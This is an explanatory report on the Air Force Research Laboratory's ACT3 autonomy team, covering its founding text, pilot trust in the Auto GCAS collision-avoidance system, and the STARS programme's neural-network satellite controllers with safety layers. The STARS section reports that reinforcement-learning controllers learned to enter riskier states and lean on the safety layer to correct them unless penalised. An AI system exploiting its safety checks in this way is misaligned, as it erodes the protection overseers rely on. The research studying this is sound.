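# Trustworthy AI-enabled autonomy for the Air Force: the views of AFRL's Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3)

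## What ACT3 is and what it means by autonomy

The Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3) is a group of government specialists in artificial intelligence at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the main research and development centre of the US Air Force and Space Force. Its stated mission is to "operationalize AI at scale" for the two services, which means moving AI from the laboratory into military use across many tasks and units. Its members have worked on neural networks that steer satellites and AI agents that fly combat aircraft. They have also made public arguments about why the Air Force needs machines that act on their own and when people should trust them.

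### Origin and organisation

ACT3 began as a recommendation in the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), which urged AFRL to set up an "Autonomy Capabilities Team". The first volume, published by the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist in 2015, dealt with how people and machines work together. According to Leslie Heck's AFRL press release, *AFRL senior autonomy scientist receives presidential civilian award*, Greg Zacharias, then the Air Force's chief scientist, wanted a companion volume on the machine side and asked Steven "Cap" Rogers to write it with him. The "3" in the team's eventual name alludes to the theatre, where a third act often resolves the conflict.

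In 2018, Rogers briefed the secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff, and both signed an endorsement of the model. AFRL's commander commissioned the team, but AFRL's *About the Autonomy Capability Team (ACT3)* gives no date for this. The closest known dates are those of the endorsement and the book's publication in March 2019.

Zacharias and colleagues proposed a new team because AFRL divides its scientists into technical directorates by discipline, which they thought separated the people who would have to build an autonomous system together. Projects that crossed directorates had no clear line of authority and depended on goodwill. The new team would have about 30 people, most of them on loan from the directorates, under a senior scientist with the power to hire and fire. Ninety per cent of personnel costs would go on the product and ten per cent on administration. The book also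 sets out fourteen working rules adapted from those of the Skunk Works, the Lockheed unit that built the Air Force's first jet fighter.

AFRL calls ACT3 "AI special operations", which refers to this way of working, not to commando missions. AFRL also describes a "start-up" business model, which is supposed to combine the long view of a university, the flexibility of a young company and the discipline of a production firm.

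ACT3 seems to differ from the book's plan in one respect. The book placed the team outside AFRL's directorates, as their equal, with a chief who reported directly to AFRL's commander. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* puts ACT3 inside the Sensors Directorate, where Rogers also held a senior post. ACT3 could still borrow staff, as the book had planned. Rogers told the Journal-News, an Ohio newspaper, that he could pull in any government employee or contractor at the laboratory.

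ACT3 was still active in mid-2025, when AFRL's page about the team advertised a seminar for 11 July. The National Academies' *Roundtable for the Department of the Air Force's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy*, a committee roster that mentions events of 2025, describes Rogers in the present tense as the team's founder and technical leader. Neither source shows whether AFRL has since reorganised the team, so its exact status in late 2026 is uncertain.

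### Who speaks for the team, and how

Rogers is ACT3's most prominent voice. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Steven K. Rogers*, gives his title as senior scientist for AI-enabled autonomy. He served 20 years on active duty, 12 of them as a professor at the Air Force Institute of Technology, then co-founded a company that used AI to detect breast cancer. His research programme, QuEST (Qualia Exploitation of Sensing Technology), is an attempt to build autonomous systems by copying the engineering characteristics of consciousness. Two other members matter for the cases that follow. Kerianne Hobbs spoke and wrote as ACT3's specialist in safe autonomy, and Terry Wilson spoke about its work on air combat AI.

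What these people have said in public comes in several forms, which deserve different weight.

- Web pages and press releases have passed through an official publicity process. They are good evidence of the mission and of the claims AFRL wants to make, and poor evidence of results. ACT3's page, for instance, carries praise for the team's design from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky died in January 2016, three years before the book came out, so his words can hardly be a verdict on what the team went on to build.
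- Interviews record what one person thought on one occasion, usually in a journalist's selection.
- QuEST talks are seminars in which members and guests try out ideas. They show how people in the team reason, including about questions they have not settled.
- Technical papers set out what the researchers built, how they tested it and what happened. They are the best evidence for a particular system, but a narrow guide to what a whole team believes, since they often have outside co-authors.

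Much of this material carries disclaimers that limit its authority. AFRL states that the views in the QuEST talks are the speaker's own and should not be read as the position of the US government, the Defense Department, the Air Force or the Space Force. Technical papers often carry similar wording, as do both volumes of *Autonomous Horizons*, although the first came from the chief scientist's own office and the second from the Air Force's university press. A statement by Rogers or Hobbs is therefore evidence of that person's own view, and of a team view only where several members say the same thing or the team has built something on that basis.

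### The basic terms

An autonomous system pursues goals independently of external control, within the bounds of the authority delegated to it. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger names the destination, the operator and traffic laws set the bounds, and the car chooses its own lane and speed.

How much a person takes part is a separate matter, for which engineers use the image of a control loop:

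- With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. A banking app that prepares a payment and waits for the customer to confirm it works this way.
- With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene, like a driver who lets adaptive cruise control hold the distance to the car ahead and keeps a foot near the brake.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. An airbag inflates before anyone could decide that it should.

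Following a 1995 definition by the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues, Zacharias and colleagues define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how competent the system really is at its task, given its authority and the consequences of its actions. Lending a friend a car shows trust. The friend's trustworthiness depends on how well he drives and on whether he is going to the corner shop or over a mountain pass in snow. Specialists call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness.

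Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward, such as points in a video game. *Autonomous Horizons II* cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. The method matters for ACT3 because nobody specifies the program's behaviour in advance, which makes it harder to check.

### *Autonomous Horizons II*

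The second volume is the closest thing ACT3 has to a founding text. The title page lists only Zacharias, but the documentation page lists four authors: Zacharias, Rogers, Michael Mendenhall of AFRL and Bert Peterson of the Air Force Institute of Technology. By 2023 Mendenhall was ACT3's chief technology officer and Gilbert L. Peterson, evidently the same Peterson, was its chief scientist. Three of the four authors thus went on to lead the team their book had proposed.

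These three discussed the book with Kevin Schmidt, a senior scientist in the team, in a two-part QuEST talk in 2023. Schmidt (2024), in *2023 Autonomous Horizons II, Part 1*, lists the topics in order. The list opens with "AI for Humanity", an event that AFRL sponsored in October 2023, and with definitions of intelligence, consciousness and qualia (the felt qualities of experience). Next are the book's origins, its picture of defended airspace, and the idea that several research fields are converging on a common framework for "responsible" autonomous systems. The book's own caption for that idea does not include the word "responsible". Schmidt (2024), in *2023 Autonomous Horizons Part 2*, lists the same topics. They include whether the computer models of human thinking hoped for in the book should also have an inverse, to help people understand the machine's logic, and whether a system should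 explain itself in something like human dialogue.

The defended airspace is what military planners call an antiaccess/area-denial environment. An enemy combines radar, passive sensors, surface-to-air missiles and cyber weapons so well that US forces have to stay hundreds of miles away. Zacharias and colleagues sketch how autonomous systems might push that boundary back:

1. Software fuses intelligence from air, space and cyberspace, picks out the important events and asks for more collection where information is missing.
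2. A strike force of crewed and uncrewed aircraft sets out, and autonomous systems coordinate cyber and electronic attacks to confuse the enemy's long-range passive sensors.
3. As the force closes in, systems on board update the picture of the threat, and propose and manage attacks on the radars that guide long-range missiles.
4. With the boundary pushed back, strike aircraft and cruise missiles destroy the remaining air defences.

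The authors base the case for autonomy on speed, reach into places too dangerous for crews, and the ability to keep working when communications fail. They also point to competition from China, whose 2017 plan was to match the United States in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Rogers made the same point to the Journal-News, saying that near peers "are taking this seriously", so the United States must as well. In 2019 this was a plausible military judgement, but the authors concede that the Air Force had made no quantitative assessment of how autonomous systems would affect mission success, and had no figures comparing the return on different technologies.

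The book deliberately gives no formal definition of autonomy. Its working idea comes from how a commander deals with a capable subordinate. People should be able to tell a system what to do, what not to do and perhaps some of the reasons, without having to tell it how. The book then lists the behaviour such a system needs under three headings.

Proficiency means that the system senses and acts on its surroundings, can reason in more than one way, works with other machines and learns from experience. In Defense Daily's *AFRL Scientist*, Rogers described systems that pass on what they have learned to others.

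The second heading is trust. To be trusted, a system must approach a problem roughly as a skilled person would, or at least let people follow its reasoning. It must also be aware of its own condition and surroundings, have an interface that suits people, and train with its human teammates. The authors set these demanding requirements because people may die when a weapon system fails, whereas a failed autonomous forklift may drop a pallet.

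The most demanding requirement is flexibility, which means that the system should be able to change its task (for example, from surveillance to jamming), its role (subordinate, equal or supervisor) and its method.

An appendix from AFRL applies this last test to eleven examples and calls none of them autonomous without qualification. A garage door opener is only automatic. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, adaptive cruise control and an air-to-air missile are automated, because none of them changes its task, its role or its way of working. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can change its method, and a self-driving car that brakes against its driver's wishes changes its role, but the appendix does not call either autonomous. The eleven examples also include the ground collision avoidance system that ACT3's members often cite as a success.

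People around ACT3 therefore use "autonomy" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, a system needs only bounded authority and independent operation, so a driverless taxi qualifies. Autonomy in the book's strict sense mostly had yet to be built in 2019. Evidence that people came to trust a narrow automated safety device does not necessarily apply to a machine that can change its own task.

The book also gives machines a larger role than talk of teamwork suggests. An earlier Air Force concept for 2035 put human battle managers in charge of many self-coordinating vehicles. The book calls this "probably upside down" and argues for putting autonomous systems at the centre of battle management. For cyber defence, where responses must take less than a millisecond, it favours taking the operator out of the loop altogether.

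### "AI plus AI" and the shared platform

Rogers's formula is "AI plus AI," by which he means innovative Airmen plus artificial intelligence, so he is not proposing to do without people. The pairing is supposed to give an advantage over a rival by letting people who know a mission shape the tools they use for it.

Heck lists five steps in the ACT3 model: a strong in-house team in preference to contracted research, pilot projects of any size that can produce a win, education for the workforce and its leaders, a strategy, and good communication across organisations. Mendenhall told Heck that Rogers's founding thesis was that the military needs its own "flexible AI", able to solve more than one problem and to work with other machines and with people, to gain an asymmetrical advantage. Rogers spoke on this theme at an industry summit in a talk called *An Enduring Asymmetric AI Advantage*, which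 covered the satellite programme STARS and the air combat programme AACO.

The book proposed increasing the Air Force's AI workforce tenfold in four years through short courses at the Air Force Institute of Technology, followed by a period on the new team. It also recommended that the service not spend research money on problems that other sectors share, unless some feature specific to the Air Force rules out their solutions.

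The technical half is the Air and Space Force Cognitive Engine (ASCE), a licence-free suite of software for building AI. Users can start work on a laptop and move it to a cluster, a large group of linked computers, without first becoming experts in using one. ASCE also packages and delivers data, which is often the slowest part of an AI project. AFRL wants AI to become "a tool in the hands of every Airman", on a do-it-yourself basis. Most of the uses it suggests are support tasks, such as civilian hiring, contract monitoring, predictive maintenance, inspection of damaged aircraft and disaster relief, but it also lists automated air combat.

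"Scale" here means many people building many tools, not a large fleet of autonomous aircraft. AFRL describes the goal and the software but doesn't say how many people use it or how many tools are in service, so ASCE is better evidence of what ACT3 wants than of what the Air Force has adopted.

Wide access also increases the number of systems that somebody has to check. The appendix to *Autonomous Horizons II* accepts that nobody can test an AI under every condition it may meet. It compares AI to Airmen, whom the Air Force cannot test in every situation either. The Air Force trains Airmen, watches how they perform and revises the training, and the appendix argues that it will have to do the same with AI.

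## Calibrated trust and the automatic ground collision avoidance system

ACT3's members often cite the success of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is older than the team. The software briefly takes control of a fighter to stop it from hitting the ground. AFRL, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it over nearly three decades, and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014.

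The software is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), this was not enough because an unconscious pilot cannot respond and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Warnings also produce false alarms, which reduce trust.

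### When the system acts

1. The software combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether it is about to hit the ground.
2. Two chevrons (arrowheads pointing at each other) appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display and move together as the danger grows.
3. The chevrons meet 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. The software then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
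4. Once the danger is past, the pilot has control again. The pilot can also override the manoeuvre, or switch the system off beforehand.

The 1.5-second figure comes from flight tests. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had recovered earlier or later than they meant to. Engineers call the time between that limit and the last possible moment to pull up the "nuisance budget". Previous designs used height above the ground rather than time, but a steep dive loses height much faster than a shallow one.

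The developers also ranked the system's requirements. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give the order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last. Pulling up earlier would leave a wider margin above the ground, but it would sometimes take control from a pilot who was handling the situation, perhaps during an attack. Pilots annoyed by such interruptions would soon switch the system off and lose its protection.

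### The number of pilots saved

In 2023, Hobbs and Li put the total saved at 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave the same figures as minimums, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's purchase of the system for its F-16s. Either the system has saved no more F-16s since 2023 or the company is repeating an old count.

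Other totals differ because they are older or cover more aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. AFRL says the system was extended to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

These saves are strong evidence that the system works, but calculating its success rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes refers to a design goal, which the engineers set by looking at past accidents.

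### Calibrated trust, with numbers

Hobbs and Li consider trust calibrated when each partner in a team understands the other's strengths and weaknesses well, which may take experience. People who overtrust a system rely on it in situations it does not suit, while those who undertrust it leave it unused where it would do better. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, use the standard terms for the resulting behaviour, misuse (relying on a system for something other than its purpose) and disuse (not using it).

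The idea did not originate with ACT3. In *AFRL Autonomy Transcript Part 2*, Overholt and Kearns, who then ran AFRL's autonomy strategy, listed calibrated trust among the problems the laboratory would have to keep working on. Overholt thought too much trust could be more dangerous than too little.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) sets out a formal test from Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities: that the person succeeds at the task (P_person), that the system succeeds (P_system), and the person's own estimate of the system's chances (P_trust).

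- Undertrust: P_trust < P_person < P_system
- Overtrust: P_trust > P_person > P_system

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot recovers from 90 per cent of dangerous dives and the system from 97 per cent. If the pilot believes the system recovers from only 85 per cent and switches it off, 100 of every 1,000 such dives end in a crash instead of 30. If the system does recover from only 85 per cent, but the pilot believes it recovers from 97 per cent and relies on it, 150 end in a crash instead of 100.

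Some misjudgements do no harm. A pilot who rates the 97 per cent system at 92 per cent underestimates it but still leaves it on, because 92 is more than 90.

The example treats the pilot and the system as alternatives, but Auto GCAS backs up a pilot who keeps flying. If the two failed independently, the system would catch all but 3 of the pilot's 100 failures. Overtrust would then show in how the pilot flies. A pilot who dived lower because the software was there, and whose own success rate fell to 60 per cent, would fail 400 times, and 12 of those failures would end in a crash. That is four times as many crashes as when the pilot flew as before, though still far fewer than without the system.

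### How pilots came to trust it

AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing, not ACT3, studied whether pilots trusted the system. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist in the wing, worked on this with colleagues at NASA and California State University, Northridge.

Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. Eleven of them plotted their initial and current trust in the system against what they thought it could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end slightly below the ideal line, where trust matches capability. Hobbs and Li say people normally do the opposite, assuming that a machine is perfect and losing faith when it errs. The difference may come from test pilots' training, as the pilots told the researchers that healthy scepticism was an integral part of it.

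There were also signs of overtrust. Three of the 15 said that the system would change how pilots fly, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower because of it. The chevrons let pilots see the manoeuvre coming, but the test pilots disagreed about them because bold pilots could also use them to judge how much lower they could fly. Koltai and colleagues warn that people who had helped to develop the system may have been biased in its favour.

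Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because of the absence of false alarms. The pilots wanted an aggressive manoeuvre that began early enough to clear the terrain but not so early that it was a nuisance. They also liked the wings-level pull-up because they had been trained to do the same. In an article on the website of Air University, the Air Force's education centre, Lyons contrasted the system with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens, which served none of its users' aims and got in their way.

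The larger study followed pilots in ordinary units from 2015 to 2018. In *Trust Research in AFRL*, Lyons (2021) reports that his team sampled about 500 F-16 pilots through yearly surveys and interviews.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
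| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

In the first year pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flying. After an error, pilots' trust depended on whether they learned its technical cause.

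The turning point in the second year was the rescue of a student pilot, which was recorded on video. Lockheed Martin describes what is probably the same incident, in which a student with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a hard turn and the software had begun to pull the F-16 up by the time he regained consciousness. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary" and the system was part of the pilots' curriculum. Pilots had practised with a related function that lets them start the recovery themselves, so the manoeuvre was familiar. A new kind of nuisance activation had worried them in the second year, but a fix was on the way.

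These results qualify a pilot's prediction, which Hobbs and Li repeat from an earlier paper on the same system, that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off. Mistakes did happen and some units did fly without the system, but trust recovered. Explanation and a good record can restore trust that one error has destroyed. Distrust of one machine also does not necessarily spread to others. In a later study by Lyons, which PsyPost reports, fighter pilots who worked with one unreliable drone did not lose trust in the others, though Lyons said the finding needed replication.

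The study has limits as evidence of calibration. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and Lyons does not report how many took part in more than one year, so the rise in trust may partly reflect who answered. The saves, the training and the technical fixes also happened over the same period, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Above all, "very high and universal" trust is calibrated only if the system deserves it. Its record suggests that it largely does, but a dramatic video would have raised trust just as much in a system with a worse record.

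### Safe, trusted and ethical use

Hobbs, of ACT3, and Bernard Li, a contractor at AFRL, use Auto GCAS in a broader argument about safety, trust and ethics. They define safety as freedom from harm during operations, and ethics as the rules societies make for the moral and just use of technology. They argue that the use of a system can be safe, trusted or ethical without being the other two, although people often treat these words as interchangeable. They also think it may be "practically impossible" to build an AI that is itself safe, trusted and ethical, and that designers should aim for safe, trusted and ethical use instead.

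The first claim is easiest to defend for trust and safety. Hobbs and Li discuss the first death that investigators attributed to a self-driving car, in which complacency about the automation was a major factor. The car was trusted and used, but it wasn't safe. Auto GCAS in its first year looks like the reverse, a safe system that many pilots doubted. A pilot who doubts the system but leaves it on because of orders is a better example than a unit that switches it off, because that unit isn't using the system at all.

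Ethics is harder to separate from safety. An aircraft that evacuates the wounded has a humane purpose, but putting patients aboard is hardly ethical if it often crashes. The Defense Department's ethical principles, which Hobbs and Li reprint, require testing an AI system's safety and effectiveness throughout its life. Ethical use therefore includes a serious effort to make the system safe. It cannot guarantee safety, since a well-tested system may still do harm, so the claim holds to that extent.

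Hobbs and Li add in their conclusion that each quality strengthens the others. The qualities can still be distinct, but the claim overstates the benefit of trust. In their own example of the self-driving car, trust makes the system less safe, so the claim holds only where trust is calibrated.

Hobbs and Li advise focusing on how a system is used because they see safety, trust and ethics as emergent properties, which something has only as part of a larger system, here a team of people and machines. They argue that calling a machine ethical raises unrealistic expectations. Auto GCAS partly supports this view, because the same software gives less protection to pilots who fly lower because they have it. Yet much of its safety comes from the software, through its choice of manoeuvre, its 1.5-second threshold, and its checks on hardware and software before it acts. Hobbs and Li also call safety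 a necessary design criterion and say that engineers can evaluate it formally. Their advice therefore fits trust and ethics better than safety.

Hobbs and Li attribute the Boeing 737 Max crashes partly to poor training and to information withheld from crews. This makes preparing users part of the designer's job, so the advice is hard to use as an excuse for blaming users for every accident.

### Trust beyond the cockpit

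In 2022, shortly after the Defense Department published its plan for responsible AI, Rogers discussed a wider kind of trust with the journalist Patrick Tucker in a Defense One interview, *The Case for Public Trust as the Core of AI*. According to the event description, the subject was confidence in military AI among end-users, warfighters and the American people. The description does not include Rogers's views on the subject, and Defense One does not seem to have published a transcript.

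The public may need different reasons from pilots to trust military AI. Pilots flew with Auto GCAS and heard about it from colleagues whose lives it had saved, but most citizens will never use a military AI system. They may also object to such a system's purpose, however well it works. Hobbs and Li recall that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, after employees protested that their work might contribute to automated warfare.

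### From a collision guard to learned controllers

Hobbs and Li state that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning or neural network. Engineers wrote its rules, and it performs one task with a single manoeuvre that pilots knew before the software existed. Nobody specifies the behaviour of a controller produced by reinforcement learning, so its users cannot learn what to expect from it by watching one pull-up on video.

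Hobbs and Li class Auto GCAS as run time assurance, a checkable safety layer that monitors a controller too complex to verify. In the F-16, that controller is the pilot. If a neural network takes the pilot's place, the record of Auto GCAS gives some reason to trust the safety layer but none to trust the network. The safety layer would also need new evidence for other tasks, which may not have a single manoeuvre that is almost always safe. Hobbs and Li themselves say that certification plans for neural networks have concentrated on uses such as machine perception, and that reinforcement learning still needs its own criteria.

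The method does carry over. The developers based the threshold on pilots' judgement, and AFRL's researchers went back to the squadrons each year and passed what they learned to the engineers.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as reliability and explainability, which Konaev and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient. Research on trust in general had also dealt mainly with conventional automation. Konaev and colleagues could not predict how learned systems would affect trust, since people might defer even more to a sophisticated machine or refuse to trust one they did not understand.

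Operators can trust even conventional automation too much. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 25 pilots missed 55 per cent of automation failures, and all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire alarm. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air defence battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in the system, which their training had encouraged.

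Newer work has begun to fill the gap. In 2021, Lyons listed transparency in machine learning as a new area for AFRL's researchers. Wang and six co-authors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, from 2021 to 2023, with an autonomous aircraft that can also carry a pilot. They traced how trust formed, held or declined over time, but only in normal operations, which are a poor guide to how combat or a serious failure would affect trust.

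## Satellites steered by neural networks within safety limits

Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) was a three-year AFRL programme on satellites controlled by neural networks. The network chooses how the satellite moves, and a separate safety layer checks its choices, much as Auto GCAS checks an F-16 pilot's. Hobbs is first author on the main paper about the programme and several related ones.

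### The argument from numbers

The number of objects launched into space each year rose from 222 in 2015 to 2,474 in 2022, according to United Nations register figures cited in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024). Each spacecraft has traditionally needed a control room of people. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can recruit and train enough people to keep that ratio. The number of satellites is also growing faster than the number of ground stations that communicate with them, and distant spacecraft face long signal delays and periods with no contact. A few operators will therefore have to supervise many spacecraft, which must make more of their own decisions.

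This is a good argument for automation, but it doesn't show that the automation has to be a neural network. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe earlier missions that didn't use one for steering. In 2007, for example, the Orbital Express experiment approached, captured and refuelled another satellite autonomously. They argue for networks partly because spacecraft processors are slow and conventional optimisation places a heavy load on them. A trained network is small and quick to run, because the training, which needs much more computation, takes place on the ground.

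The same history shows why a safety layer matters. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft was supposed to meet another satellite without help from the ground, but after a series of faults it collided with the satellite.

### How STARS divides control

1. Engineers train several networks by reinforcement learning before the mission, each with a different balance of aims, such as saving fuel or saving time. The operator picks one.
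2. The operator sets the safety limits, ranks them by priority and can switch individual limits off.
3. In flight, the network reads the state of the satellite and proposes an action, such as firing a thruster.
4. Run time assurance, the safety layer, passes the action on if it respects the limits and changes it if it does not.
5. The operator supervises on the loop, and can override the network with scripted commands.

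The team had hoped to let operators change the balance of aims during a mission, but the method was not mature enough to include. Once operators have picked a network, they have few ways to direct it other than adjusting the safety limits, so an operator who relaxes a limit to get more out of a mission gives up some protection.

The override is also limited, because it works only while the satellite is in contact with the ground. Ground stations are scarce, which is the reason for the design, so the safety layer must sometimes work with nobody monitoring it.

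### How run time assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for engineers, separates safety from a controller's other tasks. The primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, carries out the mission. The safety layer needs only the vehicle's state and the controller's latest command.

Engineers first write each limit as a function h of the vehicle's state, which is zero or more when the vehicle is within the limit. The states that meet every limit make up the constraint set. A vehicle in this set is not necessarily safe. In the tutorial's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet but is going to. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the vehicle can stay within the limits indefinitely, given what its brakes or thrusters can do. A satellite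 that is closing on another at 2 m/s and can slow down by at most 0.01 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop (ignoring orbital motion). At 100 metres, it is still in the constraint set but no longer in the safe set.

A switching safety layer replaces the whole command when necessary. It predicts where the command would take the vehicle, then simulates a backup manoeuvre from that point. If the backup would still reach a known safe state without breaking a limit, the layer lets the command through. Otherwise it switches to the backup. For a satellite near another, the safe state can be an elliptical path around the other satellite that needs no fuel and never collides with it. Auto GCAS is a switching system, with its pull-up as the backup.

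Hobbs and colleagues compare the general idea to defensive driving, in which the driver always has a way out. Hobbs also referred to driving in the title of a public talk, "Drivers Ed for Space AI", which the U.S. Air Force (2022) announced for 23 August 2022 at AFRL Inspire, an annual TEDx-style event.

Switching between controllers is fairly easy to check, but the change can be abrupt, and the system may keep switching back and forth. Switching can also end the useful part of a mission. Many spacecraft already have a crude version called safe mode, in which a faulty satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground.

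**Filtering.** The other kind, on which STARS mostly relied, makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the vehicle safe. Several times a second it solves this problem, where u is the command it sends and u_des is the one the network proposed:

- minimise ‖u − u_des‖²
- subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 for every limit

The second line is the barrier condition, which lets the margin h shrink by at most a fixed fraction α of its current value per second. The vehicle must therefore approach the limit more slowly as it gets closer, so h never falls below zero.

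Suppose a satellite must keep its closing speed v below 0.2 + 0.002d metres per second, where d is the distance to its target in metres, so that it slows down as it approaches. The satellite is 100 metres away and closing at 0.35 m/s, α is 0.1 per second, and the network outputs a command for a closing acceleration of 0.01 m/s².

- The speed limit at this distance is 0.4 m/s, so h = 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 m/s.
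- The limit itself is falling, because the satellite is getting closer. It falls by 0.002 × 0.35 = 0.0007 m/s every second.
- With a closing acceleration a, the margin therefore changes at the rate dh/dt = −0.0007 − a.
- The barrier condition becomes −0.0007 − a + 0.1 × 0.05 ≥ 0, which gives a ≤ 0.0043.

The filter cuts the acceleration from 0.01 to 0.0043 m/s². It would not have changed a request for 0.003 m/s². If the satellite were already at 0.4 m/s, the margin would be zero and the filter would make it brake at 0.0008 m/s² or more to stay within the falling limit.

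The choice of α is a compromise. At 0.5 per second, the filter would allow up to 0.0243 m/s² and leave the original request unchanged, but it would have to act more sharply later. The guarantee holds only if the thrusters can always supply the braking the condition requires. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a large set of states in which they can.

A single filter can handle several limits together, but sometimes no command satisfies them all. For instance, pointing an antenna at a ground station might turn a delicate sensor towards the Sun. McQuinn and colleagues add slack variables, which let the filter violate low-priority limits at a very high mathematical penalty. At least one limit must have no slack. Operators therefore need to know which limits the filter can violate.

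### What the programme found

Hobbs and colleagues describe a safety layer for 14 simultaneous constraints but list only 11. Some keep the satellite from colliding, straying too far, or following a path that would cause a collision if its thrusters failed. Others protect its sensors and battery, control its temperature, and maintain contact with the ground. A limit on total fuel use does not fit the barrier condition, so a switching layer enforces it. The paper cites separate studies for the movement and pointing limits, so the figure of 14 seems to describe the whole approach rather than a single test.

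The programme's hypothetical mission was to inspect a satellite from all sides. In one study, three inspecting satellites had to visit 20 fixed points around their target. When two points were less than 250 metres apart and another satellite was likely to cross the path between them, a collision was "effectively guaranteed". Networks trained with reward alone had not learned to keep the satellites apart in that situation, which strongly supports having a separate safety layer.

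The safety layer can also affect what a network learns. The team trained networks with and without it and varied the rewards. The layer helped guide the networks towards safe and successful behaviour, but they came to depend on it unless each intervention reduced the network's reward. Without that penalty, they entered riskier states and relied on the layer to correct them, like a pilot who flies lower because of Auto GCAS.

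A network that depends on the safety layer is dangerous whenever the layer fails or an operator turns a limit off. Such a network also slows the layer, which the team found solves its problem faster when the network's commands are already safe.

The neural networks and the safety layer both have to run on a spacecraft's computer. The team tested them on commercial processors and on radiation-tolerant ones, which cope better with conditions in space. The networks and most versions of the safety layer always ran in under 2 milliseconds. That is far less than the 100 milliseconds available for each command at 10 commands a second, which is fast enough for inspection. The team did not test radiation-hardened processors, which are the toughest and slowest kind and are often a decade or more behind computers on Earth.

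The team also tested the system on small drones that copied the motion of satellites at reduced scale. The system stayed on task and within its limits despite real disturbances, such as the drones' imperfect flying.

With researchers at Stanford, the team tried to remove the need for the safety layer by proving that a network was safe by itself. The network docks one satellite with another in two dimensions. They aimed to prove that it would always dock eventually from anywhere in a bounded region, and never too fast. Hobbs and colleagues call the work a state-of-the-art achievement, but say it shows that current methods can handle only small networks of inputs and actions with fairly simple motion.

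### A test in orbit

The STARS results came from simulations and laboratories, but *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a flight. The team, which included Hobbs after her move to The Aerospace Corporation, adapted research from STARS to control where a small satellite pointed. The neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

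Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added a copy of the satellite's control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its commands and showed that it issued them too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

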